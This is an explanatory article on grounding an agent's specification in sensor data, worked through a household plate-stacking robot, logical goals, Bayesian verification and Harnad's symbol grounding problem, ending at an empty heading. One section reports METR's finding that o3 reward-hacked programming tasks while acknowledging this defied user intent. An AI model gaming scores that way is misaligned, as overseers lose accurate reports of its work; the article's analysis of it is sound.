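# How an AI Agent's Specification Gets Its Meaning from Sensor Data

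## What does a specification say, and what does an agent sense?

A specification is a statement, in words or in logic, of what an agent must bring about or avoid. An agent here means any system that uses data about its surroundings to choose actions, such as a robot arm or a program that edits code. People write specifications about things and the relations between them, but the agent works from the numbers its sensors deliver. A word such as "plate" therefore has to be connected to actual plates through those numbers. Researchers call that connection grounding. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the general difficulty of making it to Stevan Harnad, who named it the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

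Take a household robot and an owner who wants one thing of it: all the plates are stacked in the cupboard.

### The owner's sentence and the robot's numbers

The owner pictures a finished kitchen, but the robot receives images, often of 224 by 224 pixels. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models in simulation, uses this size for its external cameras. Each pixel has three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue at that point, so each image contains 150,528 numbers. None of them is labelled "plate" or marks where a plate ends and the shelf begins. When a cloud crosses the sun, thousands of them change although no plate has moved.

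*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a physical robot with two arms and three cameras. Each camera records 640 by 480 pixels, which software shrinks to 224 by 224, discarding about five sixths of them. Another 14 numbers describe the arm joints and the two grippers, so the robot receives 451,598 numbers at each moment. It had six tasks. Four involved picking up an object, and two involved stacking one object on another. All six began from the same arrangement of the same four objects, so only the instruction, and not the camera images, could show which task the person wanted.

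The numbers that arrive at one moment form an observation. The state is how the world actually is at that moment, including what no sensor shows, such as a plate behind the toaster or a hairline crack. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, who propose tidying-up as a standard test for robots, treat a state as a list of the position and orientation of every rigid part of a scene. One rigid object needs six numbers for that, so six plates need 36. The robot may hold 451,598 numbers and still lack some of the 36. (A list of positions also omits dirt and cracks, which the owner may well care about.)

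A sensor pattern is a regularity in observations, at one moment or over several, that an agent can learn to recognise. Examples are pale ellipses one above another inside a dark rectangle, or the jolt in the arm's motor readings when one plate lands on another. A symbol is a mark that stands for something by convention, like the word "plate" or the name plate3 in a program. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of objects in a state. For example, In(plate3, cupboard) is true when the third plate is in the cupboard, whatever the camera shows.

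An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. Batra and colleagues write it as π(a_t; g) = Pr(a_t | o_0, …, o_{t−1}, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, g), the probability of each next action a_t, given the goal specification g and the observations o and actions a so far. The formula does not include the state, so if a plate sits behind the toaster, the policy can respond to it only through earlier observations. In a simulator, the experimenter can read the true state and use it to score the robot, but Batra and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible with real hardware.

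A reward is a number that an agent receives for what it does, such as one point whenever a plate comes to rest in the cupboard. Training adjusts the policy towards higher total reward. A success detector is a learned or programmed function that takes observations and reports whether a specification holds. *Improving Robot Success Detection using Static Object Data* (2019) gives the example of a robot that clears a table of a plate, two cups and two forks, and must detect after each drop whether one object landed in or on another. The detector in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and returns a probability that the attempt succeeded. Ideally, a success detector would give the same answer about the plates under different lighting or from a different camera angle. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*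 (2023) describes this requirement for a robot that handles gears.

### How the requirement reaches the robot

The owner can express a wish to the robot as a reward function, a logical goal, a picture or a sentence. In every case, somebody or something has to connect that description to the robot's sensor data.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, define a goal as a set of facts that must hold at the end, and a reward function as a rule that assigns a number to each pair of a fact and an action. To turn a goal into a reward, they give a positive amount r for each goal fact that holds when the agent stops and zero for everything else, and they discount later rewards to encourage the agent to finish sooner. This method can fail when the goal contains several facts. Suppose the goal is to put six plates in the cupboard, each plate takes two actions, and every action multiplies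 future reward by 0.9. With five plates in the cupboard, stopping at once earns 5r. Putting the sixth away first earns 6r × 0.9², or 4.86r, so the policy with the higher reward leaves a plate on the table. A single reward for putting away all six plates would fix this.

Both versions take facts as input, such as plate3 being in the cupboard. A camera doesn't supply this fact, so an engineer has to fit a weight sensor to the shelf, train a classifier, or stand by and press a button.

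A logical goal states the requirement in predicates: for every x, if Plate(x) then In(x, cupboard), with a further clause for the stacking. It describes the outcome and leaves the actions to a planner. Batra and colleagues note that each predicate needs a function that takes a state and returns true or false, which may be a program that compares positions with a threshold or a neural network that classifies the scene. Whoever chooses the threshold decides, for example, whether a plate that sticks out two centimetres over the edge of the shelf is "in" the cupboard. The function also needs a state as input, which the robot does not have. In the formal systems that Cohen and colleagues survey, engineers solve this problem with predefined detectors, which link the symbols to sensor data, and predefined controllers, which link them to movement.

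A photograph of the finished kitchen looks closer to the data because it consists of pixels, but it can't show plates inside a shut cupboard. Batra and colleagues count hidden objects and containment among the weak points of goal images. A photograph also records irrelevant details, such as the position of the dishcloth and the colour of the evening light, so somebody must supply a measure of which differences matter. In one alternative from the same proposal, the robot explores the tidy kitchen beforehand and must later restore it. The designer can also show it untidy kitchens so that it can learn which features are important.

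A language model can translate a sentence into a goal or a reward, though Rani and colleagues doubt that people's utterances always contain enough information for the translation. Engineers have to add information in the prompts they write for such models. In *MotorMind* (2026), a vision-language model (a neural network trained on images and text together) judges from two cameras whether a robot has finished a step. The prompt has to specify two rules that the words "the bowl to the right of the plate" don't contain: "left" and "right" mean left and right in the fixed camera's image, and movement of the wrist camera does not count as movement of an object.

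Some networks map words and images straight to arm movements, with no predicates in between. They still need a link between words and sensor data, and they learn it from demonstrations that people recorded and paired with sentences. Cohen and colleagues consider these networks more general but say they need much more data.

### What the sentence leaves open

Before anyone can supply that step, someone has to decide what the sentence requires. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that the request "store the sample safely" must identify an acceptable outcome, the interactions allowed in reaching it, and the evidence that would show completion. The sentence about the plates only partly identifies an acceptable outcome.

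| Open point | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| Which plates | The ones on the table, or every plate in the house, including those in the dishwasher and the one on the wall |
| Which cupboard | The nearest one, or the one where the family keeps plates |
| How many stacks | A single stack, or one for each size |
| Condition | A dirty plate counts as it is, or needs washing first; a cracked plate goes on the stack, or in the bin |
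| The door | Open will do, or it must be shut |
| Time | In the cupboard at some moment, or still there in the morning |

An agent can resolve few of these descriptions from camera images alone. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) uses "the cabinet where we keep the plates" as an example of a description that picks out an object by its function. To resolve such descriptions, the agent needs to know the household and its habits, which are part of the common ground that two people in the same kitchen share without mentioning it.

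A specification can leave some choices open without being defective. If the owner is equally happy with one stack or three, the robot may make either. In *AmbiK*, a dataset of kitchen instructions, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) call an instruction ambiguous when some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. Rani and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a specification underspecified if any behaviour other than the intended one would also be optimal. By that definition, the plates sentence is underspecified if the robot can take the blue plate before the white one. The looser definition fits household requests better because it focuses on the choices that the owner would regret.

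Ivanova and colleagues then sort ambiguities by how a robot should respond. The robot should ask about personal preferences, such as which of two mugs to use for coffee. It mostly doesn't need to ask about matters of common sense, since anyone who wants the salad vegetables left unwashed can be expected to say so. When safety is at stake, asking is justified even if the answer looks obvious. Under this scheme, the number of stacks is a preference, the dirty plate is a matter of common sense, and the cracked plate might be a matter of safety.

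Unnecessary questions also have a downside, which *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) quantifies. Its gate sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. The penalty is 1 for asking about a clear instruction and 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one without asking. If the robot gives probability p to "clear" and the rest to "ambiguous", the expected penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so it should act only when p exceeds 5/6. Derner presents the penalties as an operator's preferences, and an owner who hates interruptions would set them differently. Both his experiments and AmbiK describe the scene to the model in text, so they test how well a model reads an instruction once someone has turned the kitchen into a list of objects.

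Even when the meaning of an instruction is settled, the data may not show whether the agent followed it. For Chen's evaluation, one person labelled 200 videos of robot attempts, each from a different public dataset, and marked 65 as too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. A second person might have labelled some videos differently, and Chen did not measure agreement between labellers.

### Agents without cameras

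The same distinction applies to a software agent that edits code, whose sensor data are the contents of files and the output of the tools it runs. Its specification might be "this program sorts every list correctly". The state then includes how the program behaves on lists that nobody has tried, while the agent observes a few lines of text from a test run. Like the pale ellipses in the dark rectangle, "All tests passed" is a sensor pattern that can appear even when the specification is not met.

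### Recognising a goal and pursuing it

Suppose the robot's owner comes home to two plates on the table. The robot may have mistaken them for saucers and concluded that it had finished. Or it may have noticed that two plates were out of place but stayed on its charger because its training rewarded it for saving power. Better grounding would help only in the first case, where the robot fails to recognise that the specification isn't satisfied. In the second, it recognises this but has no motivation to satisfy the specification.

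Software agents provide a documented case of the second kind. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes obtained high scores on programming tasks without doing the work. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" in ten trials out of ten. On one task, METR also explicitly instructed o3 to solve it in the intended way, which made almost no difference. However, on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its conduct did match the user's intentions, and an answer given afterwards does not prove that the same judgement influenced its planning. Still, the ten "no" answers are hard to explain as a failure to understand the request.

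People disagree about how much weight each half of the problem deserves. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an online discussion, describes one such dispute. Critics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, argue that language models learned common sense quite easily and that the institute should revise its views. Its researchers reportedly reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two. It argues that training on human writing plausibly gives a model human-like concepts of honesty or helpfulness early on, but that a model can have such a concept without being motivated by it.

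The two questions about the plates need different tests. Showing the robot pictures of kitchens and asking whether the plates are away tests only recognition, since a robot could answer every picture correctly without ever lifting a plate. Watching it work tests both recognition and motivation, but if it leaves a plate on the table, that alone doesn't show which of the two was missing.

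## How can one requirement match so many sensor patterns?

Kitchens in which the plates are away can differ in how objects are arranged, as well as in lighting and camera angle. The blue plate may be at the top or bottom of the stack, and the stack may stand at either end of the shelf. The owner's requirement covers all these kitchens because it mentions only a few relations between objects. Written in logic, the requirement picks out a definite set of states, and probability theory connects that set to the robot's observations.

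### The plates requirement as a set of states

Suppose the owner has six plates and wants them in a single stack in one particular cupboard. First-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their relations, expresses this in two parts. The first part puts every plate in the cupboard:

∀x (Plate(x) → In(x, cupboard))

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "if … then". The second part puts the plates in an order in which each rests on the one before:

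∃x₁ … ∃x₆ (x₁, …, x₆ are six different plates ∧ On(x₂, x₁) ∧ On(x₃, x₂) ∧ On(x₄, x₃) ∧ On(x₅, x₄) ∧ On(x₆, x₅))

Here ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and On(x, y) means that x rests directly on y. Let φ stand for the two parts together. If the owner buys a seventh plate, φ requires it to be in the cupboard but not on the stack. A version for any number of plates would require that exactly one plate has no plate beneath it, and that no plate has more than one plate directly on top of it.

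The satisfaction set of φ contains every state in which φ is true:

Sat(φ) = {s ∈ S : φ is true in s}

where S is the set of all possible states. The robot has met the requirement when the actual state of the kitchen is a member of Sat(φ), and it doesn't matter which member. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, define an activity in the same way. Each one is a pair of sets, one of possible starting states and one of acceptable goal states, and the agent must get from some member of the first to any member of the second. They could have listed the acceptable positions of every object, but they argue that such a list would be far more specific than people's own idea of a household activity. They write the goal as a formula instead, and every state that makes the formula true counts as success.

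That includes states the owner never thought of. For example, the first part of φ, taken alone, becomes true if the robot smashes all six plates and sweeps the pieces into the bin, because no plate remains outside the cupboard. The second part rules this out because it requires six plates to exist, although the owner only meant it to describe a stack.

### Published goals of nearly the same form

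Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023), in *HandMeThat*, a text-based benchmark in which a robot has to interpret a person's requests, condensed the 100 BEHAVIOR activities into 69 goal templates in first-order logic. One template is very close to the first part of φ:

∃y (cabinet(y) ∧ ∀x (tableware(x) → in(x, y)))

To create a task, a program replaces "tableware" with a bowl, mug, plate, dish or cup. If it picks the plate, the goal is that some cabinet contains every plate. Because ∃y comes before ∀x, all the plates must be in the same cabinet. If ∀x came first, they could be in different ones. The two versions are equivalent in the scenes of Wan and colleagues, which each contain exactly one cabinet, but not in a house with four.

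The template has no stacking condition, and this benchmark doesn't allow one. The only relations between objects are "in" and "on". Plates count as receptacles, which can be in or on a fixed location such as a cabinet or a table, but not in or on another receptacle. One plate on top of another is therefore not a possible state, and no formula can require it. Srivastava and colleagues use an "on top of" predicate that applies to any two objects, so their language could express the stack.

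A small error in a formula can greatly change its satisfaction set. Another of the 69 templates concerns vegetables and fruit on two plates, and its printed version includes the condition ∃x (vegetable(x) → in(x, y₁)), where y₁ is a plate. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a spoon anywhere in the kitchen makes this condition true because it isn't a vegetable. Similar templates use "and" instead of the arrow, which is presumably what Wan and colleagues intended here. A robot that followed the printed formula literally could leave the vegetables in the refrigerator and still satisfy the condition.

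The opposite mistake produces a goal that the robot can never reach. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent in which a language model proposes goals as sets of predicates and a conventional planning program looks for actions that achieve them. One wrong predicate in the paper puts something on the surface of a cupboard instead of in it. The planner then finds no plan, and the language model has to diagnose the error. This makes a goal with too few satisfying states fairly easy to notice, whereas a goal with too many produces no error because the robot just finishes early.

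### Counting the arrangements

Even the correct formula has a very large satisfaction set. Six distinguishable plates can be stacked in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. If the shelf has 60 places for the stack, φ is true in all 720 × 60 = 43,200 arrangements.

This count ignores rotation. If each plate can face in 36 directions, ten degrees apart, the six together have 36⁶ combinations, or about 2.2 billion. Multiplied by 43,200, that makes about 94 trillion arrangements, before anyone has switched on a lamp or moved the camera. (Plain white plates would make many of these look identical, but patterned ones would not.)

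The size also depends on how one reads the owner's sentence. If two stacks also satisfy it, six plates can be divided into two stacks in 1,800 ways, counting the order within each. The two stacks can occupy 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs of places, assuming no two places overlap. That adds 6,372,000 arrangements, about 150 times as many as a single stack allows.

No robot could memorise every sensor pattern that matches a requirement, so it has to learn or receive something that all of them share. Experiments by Srivastava and colleagues suggest how much this variety lowers a learning agent's performance. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on activities with a single goal predicate and scored them from 0 to 1. When the goal was to get one object on top of another, agents scored 1 if the objects and their starting positions never changed. The score fell to 0.825 when the positions varied,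 and to 0.46 when the objects varied too. For cooking an object, the scores were 1, 0.66 and 0.265. The drop doesn't measure recognition alone, because an unfamiliar object is also harder to grip. The learning algorithm is also several years old.

Variety during training can also help. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) used *iGibson 2.0*, the simulator on which BEHAVIOR runs, to train agents to soak a towel under a tap, then tested them with an object they had not encountered before. Agents trained with one object in one position succeeded in 19% of attempts. Varying the position raised this to 79%, and varying the object as well raised it to 87%. The predicate stayed the same, but agents trained with more variety had encountered more of its satisfaction set and more ways of reaching it.

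### One state, many images; one image, many states

So far φ has been about states, but the robot has only observations. An observation model, written P(o | s), connects the two by giving the probability of each observation o when the world is in state s.

A single state can produce many observations. If a state is only a list of object positions, P(o | s) spreads its probability over all the images that different lighting, small camera shifts and electronic noise can produce. A fuller description of the state would include the sun and the camera, leaving only the noise random. In a simulator, rendering software computes the images from the physical state, so the designer controls how states map to images. In a real kitchen, nobody has an exact model of that mapping, so engineers have to estimate it or train a network that doesn't need one.

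One observation can also fit many states, some of which may satisfy the requirement while others violate it. The shut cupboard is the obvious example. In a less obvious one, from the work of Li and colleagues, a simulated fish heats up on a stove and starts to look cooked. Once the stove is off, the fish cools to room temperature but still looks cooked, because the simulator bases its appearance on the highest temperature it has reached. If the specification is to serve hot fish, the same image can show a success or a failure.

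Srivastava and colleagues measured how much this gap between state and observation hurts agents' performance. They tested agents on their 12 simplest activities and gave them ready-made actions such as grasping an object or placing it inside another. The agents made partial progress on only one activity when they had camera images and joint data, and on five when they had direct access to the full state. Perception was part of the difficulty but not all of it, since the agents made no progress on the other seven activities even with the full state.

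### How probable is it that the requirement holds?

Since the robot can rarely be sure of the state, it needs a probability that φ is true, given what it has observed. The calculation starts from a prior P(s), the probability of each state before the new observation. Bayes' rule updates it:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / Σ P(o | s′) P(s′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all states s′ and makes the results add up to 1. The world is in exactly one state at a time, so the probabilities of different states can be added. And φ is true exactly when the actual state is in Sat(φ). The probability that φ is true is therefore the total probability of the states in its satisfaction set:

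P(φ is true | o) = Σ P(s | o), summed over all s in Sat(φ)

If positions vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. After a series of observations and actions, the robot uses its belief state, which *Physical AI* defines as the probability of each state given all observations and control inputs so far.

The formula φ determines which terms are in the sum, and the observation model and prior determine their sizes. So two owners with different requirements can draw different conclusions from the same photograph. Suppose that, given a photograph of the shelf, the robot assigns probability 0.6 to one stack of six, 0.3 to two stacks of three, and 0.1 to a missing plate. The requirement then holds with probability 0.6 for an owner who insists on a single stack, and 0.9 for an owner who also accepts two.

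### The closed door

Now suppose the cupboard door is shut. From what it remembers of the evening, the robot gives a probability of 0.7 that the plates are stacked inside. The door looks the same whether they are or not, so the current image has some probability c in both cases. The update gives

0.7c / (0.7c + 0.3c) = 0.7

The value of c cancels out, so the probability stays at 0.7 even if the robot watches the door for an hour or uses a better camera.

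This assumes that the door is equally likely to be shut in both cases. If the owner shuts it nine times out of ten when the plates are away, but only half the time otherwise, a shut door raises the probability that the plates are away to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15), or about 0.81. How much a robot can infer from a shut door therefore depends on what it knows about the household's habits.

Return to the case in which the door is uninformative, and let the robot open it and look. Say the image it then gets is of a type that has probability 0.95 if the plates are there and 0.05 if they aren't. The new probability is

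(0.95 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 0.665 / 0.680 ≈ 0.978

The robot could instead get an image that has probability 0.05 when the plates are there and 0.95 when they aren't. The result would then be 0.035 / 0.320, or about 0.11. Before opening the door, the robot should assign probability 0.68 to the first kind of image and 0.32 to the second. The average of the two results, weighted by these probabilities, is again 0.7. Opening the door doesn't make success more likely on average, but it usually leaves the robot much more certain of success or failure.

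A second look of the same quality would raise 0.978 to about 0.999 if its errors were independent of the first look's, but they may well not be. If the robot mistook a white bowl at the bottom of the stack for a plate, it will probably make the same mistake from the same angle a second later. The figures 0.95 and 0.05 are made up for this example, and someone would have to measure them for a real detector.

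### How a simulator decides whether a predicate is true

The calculation assumes that each state either belongs to Sat(φ) or doesn't. Simulator designers must decide which states belong and write those decisions as code. Li and colleagues define many of their predicates with a checking function, which tests whether the predicate holds in a given physical state, and a sampling function, which produces a physical state in which it holds.

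Under their check, an object is inside a container if two perpendicular lines through the object's centre of mass each hit the container in both directions. For a plate in a cupboard, a horizontal line can hit the left and right walls, and a vertical line can hit the surfaces above and below. Because two lines are enough, the cupboard can be open at the front. A plate whose rim sticks out two centimetres over the edge of the shelf also counts as inside, since its centre is still between the walls.

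One object is "on top of" another if the two touch and the second lies directly below the first one's centre of mass and not above it. In a leaning stack of six plates, each two centimetres to the left of the one beneath, every neighbouring pair passes this check. The stack therefore passes too, although the top plate is ten centimetres out of line with the bottom one. An owner might want a stricter rule, such as that no plate's centre may be more than three centimetres out of line with the bottom plate's. A stack that is out by 2.9 centimetres would then pass and one that is out by 3.1 would fail, because the program needs an exact cutoff even though nothing important changes at three centimetres.

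Other predicates have similar thresholds. A door is open once it has moved more than 5% of its range, or more than 5 degrees if it swings through 100. An object is soaked once it has absorbed a single droplet, and it stops being dusty once half of its dust particles are gone. These are defaults, and a designer can change the last two for particular objects. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which extends the benchmark to 1,000 activities, sets parameters for many pairs of object and property, such as the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked. Even so, a plate can meet the default threshold with half its dust still on it, and its owner would probably not call it clean.

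To sample a state with one object on top of another, the program of Li and colleagues first looks up the positions in which the upper object can rest stably. It then sends imaginary rays down onto the lower object to find a flat, unobstructed area that is large enough, and places the upper object there. A designer can thus generate any number of different starting scenes from a few predicates. But the sampled states aren't representative of the satisfaction set. The program places an object only where a surface supports it fully, so it never produces the plate that overhangs the shelf, although the checking function would accept it. It also cannot sample states in which "inside" or "on top of" is false. An agent trained only on such scenes would see neat examples of success and might have trouble with untidy ones. Agents can also learn predicates from examples, and then the line between true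 and false depends on those examples rather than on a number in a program.

Checking predicates one at a time also makes it possible to score partial success. Srivastava and colleagues expand a goal into lists of simple facts, one list for each concrete way of meeting the goal. For the plates, each of the 720 orders gives a list of 11 facts: six plates are in the cupboard, and five of them each rest on a particular other plate. The score is the fraction of facts that are true in the best-matching list. If five plates are stacked in the cupboard and the sixth is on the table, nine of the 11 facts are true, so the score is about 0.82. If all six are in the cupboard side by side, the score is 6/11, or about 0.55. An owner might well prefer the second result, but it scores lower because stacking counts for almost as much as being in the cupboard.

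### Requirements over time

A checking function evaluates one state, but some requirements concern a whole period. "Stack the plates in the cupboard" requires the world to reach Sat(φ) at some moment. "Keep them stacked until morning" requires every state from now until morning to be in Sat(φ), so the satisfaction set of this second requirement consists of sequences of states instead of single ones. Srivastava and colleagues count an activity as complete as soon as all the facts in one list are true. By that rule, stacking the plates would count as complete even if the stack collapsed a second later.

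A final observation is good evidence that some requirements held over time, but poor evidence for others. If the plates are still stacked in the morning and nobody has been in the kitchen, they almost certainly stayed stacked all night, because plates don't restack themselves. *Physical AI* describes a robot that must place a sealed sample container in a cabinet, keep it upright on the way, and close the cabinet. The container can tip over in transit and be upright again on arrival, so a picture of the cabinet at the end can't show whether the robot followed the instruction, and the robot has to keep a record as it goes along.

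A designer can sometimes avoid working with whole sequences by adding such a record to the state. Li and colleagues do this for cooking. Their simulator stores the highest temperature each object has reached, and an object counts as cooked if that value is at or above the cooking threshold and below the burning threshold. A cooked fish therefore stays cooked when it cools. Similarly, a kitchen robot could store a marker that changes permanently if the stack ever falls. The requirement that the plates stay stacked until morning would then become a check on the state in the morning. But the marker is only as reliable as the sensors that set it, and a robot that was looking away when the stack fell would miss the fall.

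### What a task contains besides its outcome

Some of what the owner wants does not fit into a set of acceptable outcomes. *Physical AI*, a monograph that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released as a preprint in October 2026, divides a task into acceptable outcomes, constraints on how the robot may carry it out, preferences among acceptable solutions, and the means of verifying the result. The monograph offers this division as a way to organise a specification and does not prescribe a data format. The table applies the division to the sample container and, by analogy, to the plates.

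| Part of the task | Sample container | Plates |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outcomes | Container inside the cabinet, supported, released and upright; cabinet closed | All six plates in the cupboard in one stack, with the gripper clear |
| Execution constraints | Seal intact; upright throughout the journey | No plate chipped and nothing else broken |
| Preferences | Short travel time | Few trips; the blue plate on top |
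| Verification | Check that the container is in place and the cabinet closed | Look inside after the last plate, before shutting the door |

The outcome for the container includes two predicates that φ lacks, "supported" and "released", which exclude a robot that reaches into the cabinet and holds the container there. φ would accept a robot that held the whole stack in mid-air inside the cupboard, so the owner should add that the gripper has let go.

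Execution constraints rule out some ways of reaching an acceptable state. Srivastava and colleagues also measure part of this separately from success, by recording how far the agent displaced objects and how many logical facts about the scene it changed. A robot could therefore get a full score for the plates while rearranging the rest of the kitchen, and only these secondary measures would reveal it. Preferences rank the members of the satisfaction set without changing the set. Whether a requirement is a constraint or a preference depends on the owner. For example, a time limit is a constraint if the owner has guests coming at eight, but a preference if the owner has gone to bed.

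The outcome is a state of the world, but the robot can verify it only through observations. A door that looks closed may not have latched, and a robot that has only sent the command to close it has even less evidence. *Physical AI* therefore recommends letting a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. Suppose the owner wants the robot to report success only at a probability of 0.95 or more, and failure only at 0.05 or less. In front of the closed door, the probability of success is 0.7, so the check returns "unknown" and the robot should open the door. If it then gets the favourable image, the probability rises to 0.978 and it can report success. The unfavourable image lowers the probability to about 0.11, which is still "unknown", so the robot should look at the shelf again, preferably from a different angle, before searching the house for plates.

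## What is the symbol grounding problem, and why does it affect specifications?

The formula φ describes the owner's kitchen correctly as long as Plate stands for plates and In stands for being inside, but nothing in the formula gives the symbols those meanings. Suppose an engineer replaces Plate with P17, In with R4 and cupboard with c2 throughout a planning program. The program still finds the same plans, because it only compares the shapes of the symbols. It would also find them if P17 stood for pigeons and c2 for a loft. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, without a person to interpret them.

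### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine based only on their shape. The rules are also made of tokens, and a person can systematically interpret the whole system as being about something. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although one can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it doesn't contain that rule in explicit form. A planner that works on φ is a symbol system, so it has the symbol grounding problem.

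Harnad took his first example from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself carrying out by hand a program that answers Chinese messages as well as a native speaker would. He would do everything the computer does and still not understand a word. Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either. Harnad compared the symbols in such a program to the words in a book, which get their meaning only from readers.

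*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, however, that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas the criticism by Harnad, a psychologist, applies only to AI that works with symbols. It adds that Harnad thinks the problem can be solved.

Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition contains more unknown characters, which the learner must also look up. If Chinese is the learner's second language, the task is difficult but perhaps possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages using their first language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is the learner's first language, Harnad thinks the task is impossible and that even the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help, a claim that language models have since made controversial.

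He doesn't think every program needs grounded symbols. An automated dictionary, for example, can work without them. But he suggests that grounding could improve performance in robotics and machine vision, both of which a robot needs to find plates.

### From camera images to words

Harnad's proposed solution starts from two abilities: telling things apart and identifying what they are.

A system needs only iconic representations to tell two horses apart. These are analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors. The system lays one copy over another and registers how much they differ. For a plate, the copies would be ellipses that get narrower as the camera moves down towards the level of the table. A robot could register that two of these views differ without having a category for plates.

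A system can't identify objects from iconic representations alone, because there are too many of them and they shade into one another. A plate seen from a low angle may look more like a tray than like the same plate seen from above. The system therefore also needs categorical representations, which keep only the invariant features, those that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything they might be confused with. Those features depend on what else is in the kitchen. If the owner has no other round dishes, roundness is enough to identify a plate, but the system would also need size to rule out saucers and depth to rule out soup bowls.

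Harnad expects such revisions. People might first pick out gold by its shiny yellow look, then discover fool's gold and need better features to tell the two apart. "Gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out.

Some feature detectors may be innate, but most have to be learned from experience. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them. The network receives sensory copies with feedback about their names, and adjusts the weight of each feature until it names the copies correctly.

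At this point "plate" is only a label that the network produces for certain inputs. It becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other labels into descriptions. Harnad's example is "zebra", which he defines as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes, but had never seen a zebra, could identify one at first sight from this description. "Horse" and "stripes" are grounded directly, through the senses, while "zebra" is grounded indirectly, through those two words. Harnad holds that some set of words must be grounded directly, but it need not include "horse".

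### Cupboard, stacked and all

The zebra definition needs more than its two words. A scene with a brown horse next to a striped awning also contains a horse and stripes, so the definition has to specify that the stripes are on the horse. The sentence about plates depends even more on such relations.

"Stacked" describes an arrangement, so the robot can't learn it from the look of any single plate. It could learn "on" from example pairs of objects, some with one resting on the other and some side by side. The second part of φ then defines a stack indirectly, using "plate" and "on". The camera might not be enough to learn "on", since a plate can touch the one below while leaning on the wall. The robot might have to push the plate to find out what holds it up.

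An indirect definition of "cupboard" might be a box with a door and shelves, but a refrigerator fits that too. A cupboard also looks very different when its door is open. The robot might learn more by opening doors to find out what is behind them than by collecting pictures of doors. Harnad mostly leaves movement out of his account, though he says grounding through action will be as important as grounding through the senses.

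"All" is harder because it has no appearance. In a footnote, Harnad says that his scheme also needs some logical words, such as "not", "and" and "all", but he doesn't explain where the system gets them. One answer is that "all" gets its meaning from a rule for using it. To check whether all the plates are in the cupboard, the robot goes through them one by one and returns "true" if none of them is outside it. The rule needs no sensory data, but to apply it the robot needs a list of the plates and some reason to think that the list is complete.

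"All the plates are in the cupboard" is equivalent to "no plate is anywhere else". A single image of a plate on the table refutes it, but no single image can confirm it, because a plate might be in another room. To confirm it, the robot would need a record of where it has searched, or a reliable count of how many plates the household owns. In practice, relating "all" to the sensor data depends on how the robot detects "plate" and "in", and on this record or count.

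### Why a longer definition may not help

Suppose the robot can't connect "stacked" to its camera images, and the owner adds the definition "each plate rests on the one below, with the rims parallel and the centres aligned". The robot now has to connect "rests", "rim", "parallel" and "centre" to its images as well. Defining "rests" as "is supported by" only gives it another phrase to connect.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to analyse a dictionary as a network of words. A reader can learn some new words from definitions but not the entire dictionary, because the definitions eventually lead back to one another. The paper looks for a small set of words that, once learned by other means, would let a reader learn all the rest from definitions. Switching from English to logic doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for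 Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the criticism to representations in first-order logic, the notation of φ.

Harnad used the same argument to explain why the hand-written AI programs of his time broke down. A program might answer questions about a scene correctly but lack the information that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer could add a rule about telephones, but another gap would appear elsewhere. A current language model would be unlikely to fail on this example. That makes the example weaker evidence than it was in 1990, but the point about definitions doesn't depend on it.

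A longer definition helps if it ends in words that the robot can already connect to data. If the robot can detect contact and estimate the position of a plate's centre, the owner can define a stack as plates that touch, with their centres at most three centimetres out of line. The checking functions in BEHAVIOR's simulator work this way, except that they read contact and position from the simulator's true state. In a real kitchen, each of these measurements needs its own detector, which will sometimes be wrong. Someone who refines a specification therefore has to ask which measurement will determine whether each new word applies.

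### Tying a name to one object

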